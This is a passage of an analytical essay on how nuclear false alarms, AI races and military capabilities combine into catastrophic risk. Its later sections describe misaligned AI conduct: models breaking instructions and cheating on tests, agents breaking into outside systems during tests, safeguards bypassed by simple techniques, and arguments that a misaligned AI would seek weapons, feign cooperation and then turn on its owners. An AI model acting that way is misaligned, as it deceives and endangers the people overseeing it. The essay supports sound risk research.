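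The results also imply that roughly one crisis in three would end in inadvertent war, which is hard to believe. That figure comes from dividing the 1% mean risk from crises by the average assumed frequency of crises, about 2.7% a year. Because the published figures are rounded, the model's actual output could be nearer one in five or one in two. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but they also warn that the model leaves out many ways for things to go wrong. They advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. One such trend is that more time for decisions lowers the risk. In the model, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed that the other was doing so.

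Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) also used NORAD's data in an earlier study, *Accidental Nuclear War*. They calculated that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. A leader could still refuse to launch, so this is not the probability of war. The estimate also depends on their view that both superpowers would feel forced to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis.

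Marsh had already criticized an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference as a false alarm. NORAD called an event a false alarm only when its system showed missiles heading for defended territory. The number of conferences had grown partly because sensors had become more sensitive and the Soviet Union was testing more missiles. If many of the alarms in the data were never convincing, both the 1986 estimate and Barrett and colleagues' crisis figures are too high.

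Marsh calculated how much protection a second sensor can offer. Serious false alarms occurred about once a year, so if a president were willing to retaliate on a single unconfirmed alarm, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year. If two kinds of sensor had to agree, an accidental war would require a second false alarm to begin within about 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected wait would be at least 525,600 ÷ 27, or about 19,467 years.

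The 19,467-year figure assumes peacetime and independent false alarms. Barrett points out that requiring satellites and radars to agree does not stop false alarms that arise outside the sensors, such as the one caused by a faulty chip in 1980. A crisis also weakens this protection if officers treat political tension as the second confirmation. That would eliminate most of the 19,467 years, even if the sensors stayed just as reliable.

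### Fourteen paths to nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues treat crises and false alarms as independent events that sometimes coincide. The Florida warning suggests that this is too simple, because the crisis had disrupted the routine that would have prevented the alarm. Baum and colleagues allow for such links in a broader model of 14 ways that a nuclear war could start. In six of them, a state facing a real threat, such as a conventional war, knowingly strikes first. The other eight begin with a false belief that a nuclear attack has already started. Four of these follow a nuclear explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack. The remaining four follow a false alarm, which can come from a military exercise, a harmless event such as a rocket launch, human error or a technical glitch. The yearly rate of nuclear war is

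λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F.

Here λ_T is the yearly rate of real threats and P_T is the chance that one leads to a first strike. λ_F and P_F are the same quantities for false beliefs.

Baum and colleagues argue that high tension raises all four quantities. For example, states hold more exercises when tensions are high and are more likely to mistake an exercise for an attack. If a crisis doubled both λ_F and P_F, the danger from false beliefs would quadruple. But harmless events such as rocket launches happen at about the same rate regardless of tension. The model doesn't assign numbers to any of these quantities. Eight of the 14 scenarios start with a false belief, but this doesn't mean that mistakes are more likely to cause war than deliberate decisions.

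### The sceptical case

Podvig argues that the 1983 alarm was much further from causing a war than the usual story suggests. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Political and military leaders first had to confer and issue a preliminary command, which only opened the channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, leaders could choose not to respond.

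In 1983, the first alarm appears to have passed automatically up the whole chain of command, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. Podvig finds no evidence that his superiors were preparing to treat the alarm as real or that the General Staff considered acting on it. If they had believed it, they would probably have done no more than issue the preliminary command.

He is equally doubtful about the 1995 alarm. No disinterested source with relevant knowledge has confirmed that anyone activated the nuclear briefcases that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. If no one activated them during the alarm, the model loses its only case of a leader facing a high-level alarm. Oddly, its assumed average chance that a leader facing such an alarm in a calm period would launch then rises from one in three to one in two, because it has no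 record of a leader holding back.

Other incidents support Podvig's view that Soviet commanders were slow to trust alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a training program during an official's visit without telling headquarters. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, and an army command center cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. Nobody started the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

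Barrett and colleagues' estimates assume that Soviet and Russian procedures work much like American ones. This is a serious problem, because a country that waits for explosions before retaliating is far less likely to start a war over a software error.

The argument is less reassuring about crises. One safeguard Podvig identifies is the expectation that nuclear war would follow a long period of escalation, which let officers dismiss alarms that came without one. In 1960, a new American radar reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Officers doubted it partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York. A crisis removes this kind of reassurance. Petrov could not have pointed to a lack of escalation, though he would still have had his other two reasons for doubt. The General Staff could also have raised the readiness of its forces before any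 alarm sounded.

Russia's procedures may also have changed. Since 2020, its published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain, and that Russia's basic procedures remain the same. But he says that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

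### Survivorship and missing records

No inadvertent nuclear war has happened, but this is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, is enough to reject an annual probability above about 8% with 95% confidence. That record is too short to distinguish an annual probability of 2% from one of 0.02%.

The record is weaker still for crises, although an alarm during a crisis is the situation that matters most for a hybrid scenario. When applied to three crises that ended without inadvertent war, the same calculation cannot rule out a 60% chance of war in each. If only the Cuban missile crisis counts, it cannot rule out 90%. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, 15 of them under the headings for false alarms. Only two of the 15 came while US forces were on raised alert over Cuba: the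 Florida warning and a false signal on 2 November through a channel set up for a Western spy in Moscow.

The historical record also has a survivorship problem. If a false alarm had caused a large enough war, few people or none would be left to study it. The absence of such a war therefore does not show whether the risk was small or the survivors were lucky. Near misses provide some evidence, but experts disagree about how close they came to war. Baum and colleagues cite one review that found many close calls and another that found none since the Second World War.

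The surviving records may also omit some incidents and exaggerate others. NORAD stopped releasing figures on false alarms in the mid-1980s, and there is almost no documentary evidence about Soviet accidents, though Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. Much of what is known about the Soviet side comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, which can make an event seem more dramatic than it was.

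There is therefore good evidence that complex warning systems produce false alarms and that people usually catch them in calm periods. A crisis probably makes the same alarm more dangerous, given Blair's account of NORAD and the reasons officers gave for their doubts, but estimating how much more dangerous is largely a matter of judgment.

### What carries over to AI

If commanders need less evidence during a crisis to conclude that an attack is under way, an AI system that behaves unexpectedly could supply that evidence as easily as a faulty chip, because the mechanism does not depend on the source of the fault. The Cold War numbers don't apply to AI systems, since they describe particular sensors and missiles.

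Marsh's calculation also suggests that a second safeguard is valuable to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Two AI systems built on the same underlying model may make the same mistake, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. A human reviewer who already expects an attack isn't fully independent either.

A false missile alarm is resolved sooner than an AI intrusion is likely to be. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government that waits will soon know whether the alarm was real. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks may have longer to decide how to respond, but no single event will reveal whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.

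More reliable technology may also improve safety less than expected. Podvig found that Soviet operators doubted alarms partly because their equipment failed so often. In Barrett and colleagues' model, reducing the number of false alarms likewise raises the estimated chance that officers will take any one of them seriously, which cancels part of the benefit. If AI makes warning systems more accurate, officers will have less practice in rejecting false alarms and less reason to doubt one that comes during a crisis.

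## How do rivalry and war lead to hasty deployment of misaligned systems?

Rivalry can lower the standard of proof for believing that an AI system is safe, much as a crisis can lower it for believing that an attack is under way. Suppose a company finds that its newest system sometimes ignores limits on its access. If nobody else has a comparable system, the company loses six months of sales by delaying release six months for repairs. If a rival is about to release one, the company could also lose its lead, so managers shorten the tests. They also become more willing to dismiss an ambiguous result as a quirk, because treating it as a warning could mean falling behind. The system goes into service with a fault that the company knew about or would have found with more time. A government at war faces the same choice with higher stakes, because it may lose lives or territory during a delay.

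Rivalry can make it rational for a government to build an AI system even when the danger is extreme. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to complete an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead and a 20% chance that China will build one if it stops. It considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Without the rival, it would not have this reason to accept a 10% risk.

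The first atomic bomb is a partial precedent for hasty deployment. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to delay. Further calculations made this look improbable, but Teller and others were still worried when the test took place in 1945. One reason for the haste was uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. The physicists did check the danger before the test, but urgency overrode their remaining doubts, which turned out to be mistaken.

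### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced the problem to a simple game that later models extend. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

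A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. When µ is large, differences in capability decide most races, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

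Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it s × e, and the total gain is εse/µ.
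- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε in those cases, which costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n. This gives

s = µ/(en), and a probability of disaster of 1 − µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the probability is zero.

If two teams are bitter enemies (n = 2, e = 1 and µ = 1), each chooses s = 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls to 0.5, each chooses s = 1 and the probability falls to zero. If there are five bitter enemies instead of two, each chooses s = 1/5 and the probability rises to 80%.

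The equilibrium changes when teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones, which expect to win anyway. If everyone knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by dropping enough precautions to win. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a team that leads by 0.9 takes a 10% risk of disaster, while one that leads by 0.3 takes a 70% risk.

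The formulas for the three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Enmity and µ determine whether risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or when they know everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when µ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case, if there are many teams, the winner is unlikely to be one of the weak ones that take risks.

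In the version where no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the risk is zero if there is no enmity between teams or if skimping on safety gives too little advantage. A disaster therefore requires both a hostile rivalry and a technology that rewards haste, which makes it a hybrid scenario in the strict sense. The percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. In the model, teams choose once, cannot pause, know exactly how dangerous their AI is, and never go to war.

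### Luck, catching up and pausing

In the original game, the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Their parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much a lead in the score improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance when m is 6 but only about 52% when m is 1. Lower decisiveness usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners then adds little to a state's chance of winning. It also weakens the finding that open knowledge of everyone's capability can be more dangerous than private knowledge. In one example with high enmity, this finding holds only when m is above about 6.

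Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. States then take fewer precautions, because each state's care removes only part of the danger. This version is closer to AI development, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind holds off deploying if the rivalry is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance. If the rivalry is bitter and the gap is small, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand. The shared risk falls if that state catches up, so a neck-and-neck race is not always the most dangerous kind. The paper also finds that making a technology safer doesn't always reduce the total risk, because states respond by deploying more dangerous versions. Progress in alignment could be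 partly lost as a result.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm does better by pausing when it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pausing can be an equilibrium. Restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress, because one can build a large lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information adds danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't react to what a rival does.

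*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for how racing affects the risk of catastrophe. In its example, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power devoted to research extends the transition to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Without the limit, raising every company's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25% only lowers the chance to 54%.

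The 18 months and the 75% are judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Gan also sets the strength of the competition at whatever level makes the companies choose the fast pace. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to race despite a 75% risk, but it isn't evidence that they would.

### The three dangers of a race

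These models mostly treat a race as a problem of safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a contest between the United States and China to reach superintelligence carries three dangers:

- **Being overtaken.** At most one side can win, and it may not be the one that started the race.
- **War.** Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and its power is hard to measure, so both sides may expect to win. A state that fears falling permanently behind may attack first. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already lead to a war.
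- **Loss of control.** A race leaves less time for alignment research, diverts money from it and encourages secrecy, and it makes cooperation on safety harder.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage before other states caught up, and methods of control might not keep pace with it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. To succeed, a state would have to avoid war, then loss of control, then this concentration of power. If each had a 20% chance of stopping it, for example,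 its chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

Both works mostly treat the dangers as separate reasons not to race. Racing makes each danger more likely, and any one of them could be disastrous on its own. In some passages, though, one danger affects another. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of being overtaken could lead officials to accept a high risk of losing control. The formal models have the same mechanism, with enmity in place of fear.

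However, steps that reduce the danger of war may increase the danger of losing control of AI, and vice versa. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might refrain from attacking an American project if it thought it could win the race itself, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. A large lead would let the leader take more precautions, as in the game with open information, but it would also give the losing side more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

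These trade-offs matter for a common argument in favor of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and Washington would use its lead for safety. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Rendall and colleagues estimate the size of any of these interactions, so their combined effect on total risk is unknown.

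### Has competition weakened safeguards?

It is hard to prove that a company released a system early because of competition, since this requires knowing what it would have done without rivals, but public statements and policies provide indirect evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that other industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. The heads of competing companies thus favored a slower pace than the one they were setting. Critics warn that government limits on AI could mainly protect the leading companies' profits, so these executives have a financial interest in the question.

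On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord suggests that competition doesn't always lead companies to drop safeguards. But Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still has as much to gain by hurrying.

The link between rivalry and weaker rules is more explicit in US policy. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. They also report that in early 2025 the government moved to dismiss most federal employees working on AI, including AI safety. The dismissals are weaker evidence, because they targeted recent hires throughout the government and competition with China doesn't explain them.

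The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the clearest example of a military customer clashing with a developer's safeguards. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors doing Pentagon work.

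Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider it a security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering whether to seek further review.

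The case shows that a government can make safeguards expensive for a company that insists on them. A competitor that accepts all lawful uses has an advantage in winning the same work. The ruling may also make problems less visible. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

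The evidence that rivalry leads to hasty deployment is weaker. The dispute was about permitted uses, not testing for misalignment, and Press Rundown traces it to failed negotiations rather than to a particular war or a rival's progress. The issues of permitted use and misalignment overlap for autonomous weapons. A person who has to approve each attack may catch a system's mistake, so dropping that requirement removes a protection against misalignment as well as misuse.

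### Does a race have to happen?

A leader that fears losing control has its own reason to be careful, with or without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case supports this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to two states that can either pause or race toward superintelligence, where racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider losing control bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If only the leader does, it pauses while the other state races to overtake it. If the two are almost level and neither is frightened enough, both race. The leader's caution therefore avoids the risk only if the trailing state shares its fear. Gan similarly finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

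A developer would also bear only part of the losses from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. A risk that is tolerable for a company's shareholders could be far too high for the public, even if the company judges its own interests correctly.

Another objection is that the supposed opponent may not be racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public statements or behavior that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has loosened its limits on advanced chip sales to China. This is reasonable evidence about the present, though a secret program would be hard to detect. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the competition will intensify as the technology gets closer.

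A state can also hurry because it overestimates how hard a rival is racing. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had built 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If China is not racing to build AI, it has less reason to attack an American project or to cut corners on its own. But American developers may still cut corners if they believe China is racing.

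Such beliefs can also become self-fulfilling, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one. AI companies contribute to this talk. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States must stay ahead of China and has limited time to secure its position. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, replies that the deadline is unfounded, noting that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027.

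Katzke and Futerman describe the decision to race or hold back as a trust dilemma, in which each state's best choice depends on what it believes its rival will do. Each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

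With these payoffs, even a little trust is enough to prevent a race, and calling a race inevitable does harm because it convinces each government that p is close to zero. But the payoffs are invented, and the conclusion depends on how much a government expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 11 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and trust alone could not prevent it. Katzke and Futerman think the real payoff is low because even the winner might face war, an uncontrollable system or the loss of its own democracy. They propose an agreement with inspections, so that each side can check that the other is holding back. Other strategists would rather deter a rival's project by threatening to sabotage it.

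## How could capabilities built for attack reach misaligned systems?

Arms races produce weapons as well as hasty deployments, and a misaligned AI system might be able to use those weapons. It would then only need to gain access to what governments and companies had already built, instead of developing its own means of doing serious harm, during which people might notice and stop it.

Capabilities built for attack could reach a misaligned system in three ways. The system may already have them because developers trained them into a general model that also does ordinary work. People may give the system lawful access to weapons, networks or command software. Or attack tools and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) may leak or be copied.

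### Attack skill in a general model

Some developers sell one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), announcing the November release, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the safeguards flag requests on sensitive topics and pass many of them to a less capable model. The first pair, introduced in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), worked the same way, and the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

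The skill is therefore in the weights that both products share, and the safeguards control who can use it. A copy of the model repairing a shop's website has the same underlying ability to attack networks as a copy testing a power company's defenses. Models other than the flagship also have the skill. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off.

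Safeguards of this kind can fail. Within weeks of Fable 5's release, a technique for bypassing its safeguards prompted US export controls. A new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

A more basic limit is that Anthropic designed these safeguards against misuse, which starts with a user's request. A misaligned model might begin an attack in the middle of a harmless task, as agents did in 2026 when they broke into outside companies' systems during tests. A filter that checked only the request would miss the attack. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which could reveal such an attack, though perhaps only afterward.

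Leaving the skill out would be difficult, because a programmer has to find a flaw before either fixing or exploiting it. Military and civilian AI are also becoming harder to separate. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that general models are taking over functions that once needed specialized ones.

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that anyone can download, has already shown both attack skill and partial misalignment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that when the security company Irregular tested the model, it succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions. Because the tests were separate, they don't show the model using its attack skill for a purpose that nobody had given it.

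### Lawful access to weapons and command systems

A system with lawful access doesn't need to break in, so it can be dangerous without being especially capable. In a 2018 book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger list five functions a state might give a military AI: planning strategy, controlling drones and other forces, running nuclear early warning and automatic retaliation, developing new weapons, and waging cyberwar. They argue that a failure in any of the five could be catastrophic even if the system never improved itself.

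Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) are more selective in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across several regions, within a few years, which is a far lower threshold than the death of a large share of humanity. A weapon that can't meet their threshold can't kill a large share of humanity either, though one that meets it might still fall far short of that.

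They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach even the lower threshold soon. They discuss an estimate that killing 100,000 people with small armed drones would cost $40 million, which a state could easily afford. But killing millions would take far more drones than armies were buying. According to a 2019 forecast, militaries worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones in ten years, while consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 alone. The full-scale war in Ukraine has since made small attack drones a mass-produced weapon, so limited production is now a weaker reason for their conclusion. Their other reason, that states already have weapons at least as destructive, still holds.

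Maas and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a much greater concern, since AI can affect an arsenal that is already large enough. They describe six ways this could happen:

- A state lets AI authorize launches or choose targets.
- AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders overestimate a rival's AI, and people make decisions in haste.
- AI runs systems on which nuclear forces depend, such as electrical grids, and a fault spreads.
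- AI distorts the information that leaders rely on.
- An attacker uses AI to break into nuclear command networks.
- AI makes it easier to find an enemy's nuclear forces, for example by tracking submarines, so that striking first looks more attractive.

Lawful access matters most for launch decisions and for the systems that support nuclear forces. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating launches, and senior US defense officials have said that a human will always take part. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, but kept a few human operators in it. Supporting systems, such as power grids, may get less scrutiny because people don't think of them as nuclear weapons.

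An AI-enabled break-in requires skill but no permission. In 2023, Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI for cyberattacks. Models have since become able to build complete attacks on their own, so this scenario is now more plausible.

### Leaked tools and copied weights

Spies have sometimes helped a rival catch up on a weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger write that espionage aided the Soviet nuclear program, and that some spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on secrets in the hope of creating a more balanced world. But Maas and colleagues write that espionage and reverse engineering have been of limited help to militaries trying to match an adversary's most advanced technology. A copied AI model is already complete and needs only enough computing power to run, whereas someone who steals the plans for a fighter aircraft still has to build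 a factory.

Theft is often unnecessary because some developers publish their models' weights. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that these models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

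In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used different tests and an earlier model, GLM-5.2, so the two estimates don't show whether the gap has since grown. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so this result may overstate what either model could do against a well-protected target.

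The lag is roughly how long a given level of attack skill stays with companies that can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. If someone stole a company's newest model, there would be no lag. AISI points out that once a model's weights are published, anyone can remove the safeguards and run copies in private, and the developer can't undo the release. In simulated tests described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of other open-weight models.

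If a model turns out to be misaligned after its developer has published the weights, the developer can release a repaired version but can't replace the copies already in use. Some owners may have retrained their copies for malicious purposes. A misaligned system with little attack skill could also run a more skilled open-weight model as a tool. It would need computing power and network access to do so, so people would have some chance of noticing.

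### Would a misaligned system want weapons?

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that military capability is useful to almost any self-improving AI, whatever its final goal. They build on the idea of convergent goals, which are intermediate aims that help achieve many different final goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An AI that wants to exist for a long time, or whose goals cover the whole Earth, will come into conflict with others. Its creators could switch it off, states could attack it, and other teams could build a rival AI, so it has a reason to acquire the means to defeat them. A benevolent AI would also have a reason to acquire such means, because it could protect people everywhere only if it could stop dangerous AIs everywhere.

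The first self-improving AI may win by subtle means if it quickly leaves every rival behind. If progress is slow, several AIs of similar strength may face one another, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to invest more in destructive weapons.

They also think military projects would have an advantage. An AI that rebels early has to escape its creators while improving itself, whereas one that cooperates gets their help with its development and its enemies. The cooperative AI could still turn on its owners after they had used it to take over the world. In that case, lawful access would be the easiest way for a misaligned AI to acquire an arsenal, and its earlier good behavior would be poor evidence that it was safe.

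The argument shows that weapons would be useful to an AI, but the AI might still not seek them. Trying to get them could expose the system and lead people to shut it down, and an AI with modest or short-term goals might have little to gain. The conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because Turchin and Denkenberger's definition of militarization covers any instrument that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, including hacking. However, a partially misaligned system could do harm with a weapon without wanting power, for instance by taking a reckless shortcut in a task its operators gave it.

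Whether AI systems would improve themselves is also uncertain. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people do. Turchin and Denkenberger recognize the same problem but expect competition to push AIs toward riskier forms of self-improvement. If Salib is right, AI systems may depend on human-made weapons for longer.

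### Would a very capable system need them?

An extremely capable system might not need anything people had prepared. Turchin and Denkenberger write that a "young" AI could cause a global catastrophe only by simple means, such as provoking a nuclear war. If it could develop its own advanced technology, it could probably take over the world without killing anyone.

A simple formula shows what this implies. Let d be the chance that a misaligned system can develop its own means of causing a catastrophe, and r the chance that it can obtain and use means that people have prepared. If the two are independent, the chance that it has at least one is

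1 − (1 − d)(1 − r) = d + r(1 − d).

Prepared weapons therefore add r(1 − d). In this invented example, they add most in the middle of the range:

| System's capability | d | r | Added by prepared weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| Middling | 5% | 50% | 47.5 points |
| Very high | 95% | 90% | 4.5 points |

This interaction matters mainly for systems of middling capability, because weaker systems can't get hold of the weapons and very capable ones hardly need them. An important exception is a weak system with lawful access, which can raise its r from 2% to 50%. Prepared weapons then add 50 points, even though the system is no more capable than before.

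A middling system may be capable enough to be a serious threat. Autonomous agents don't need superintelligence to plan and carry out cyber operations from start to finish, and the survey *AI in War and by the Military* describes a 2025 argument by Dubber and Lazar that such agents are the most urgent danger from military AI.

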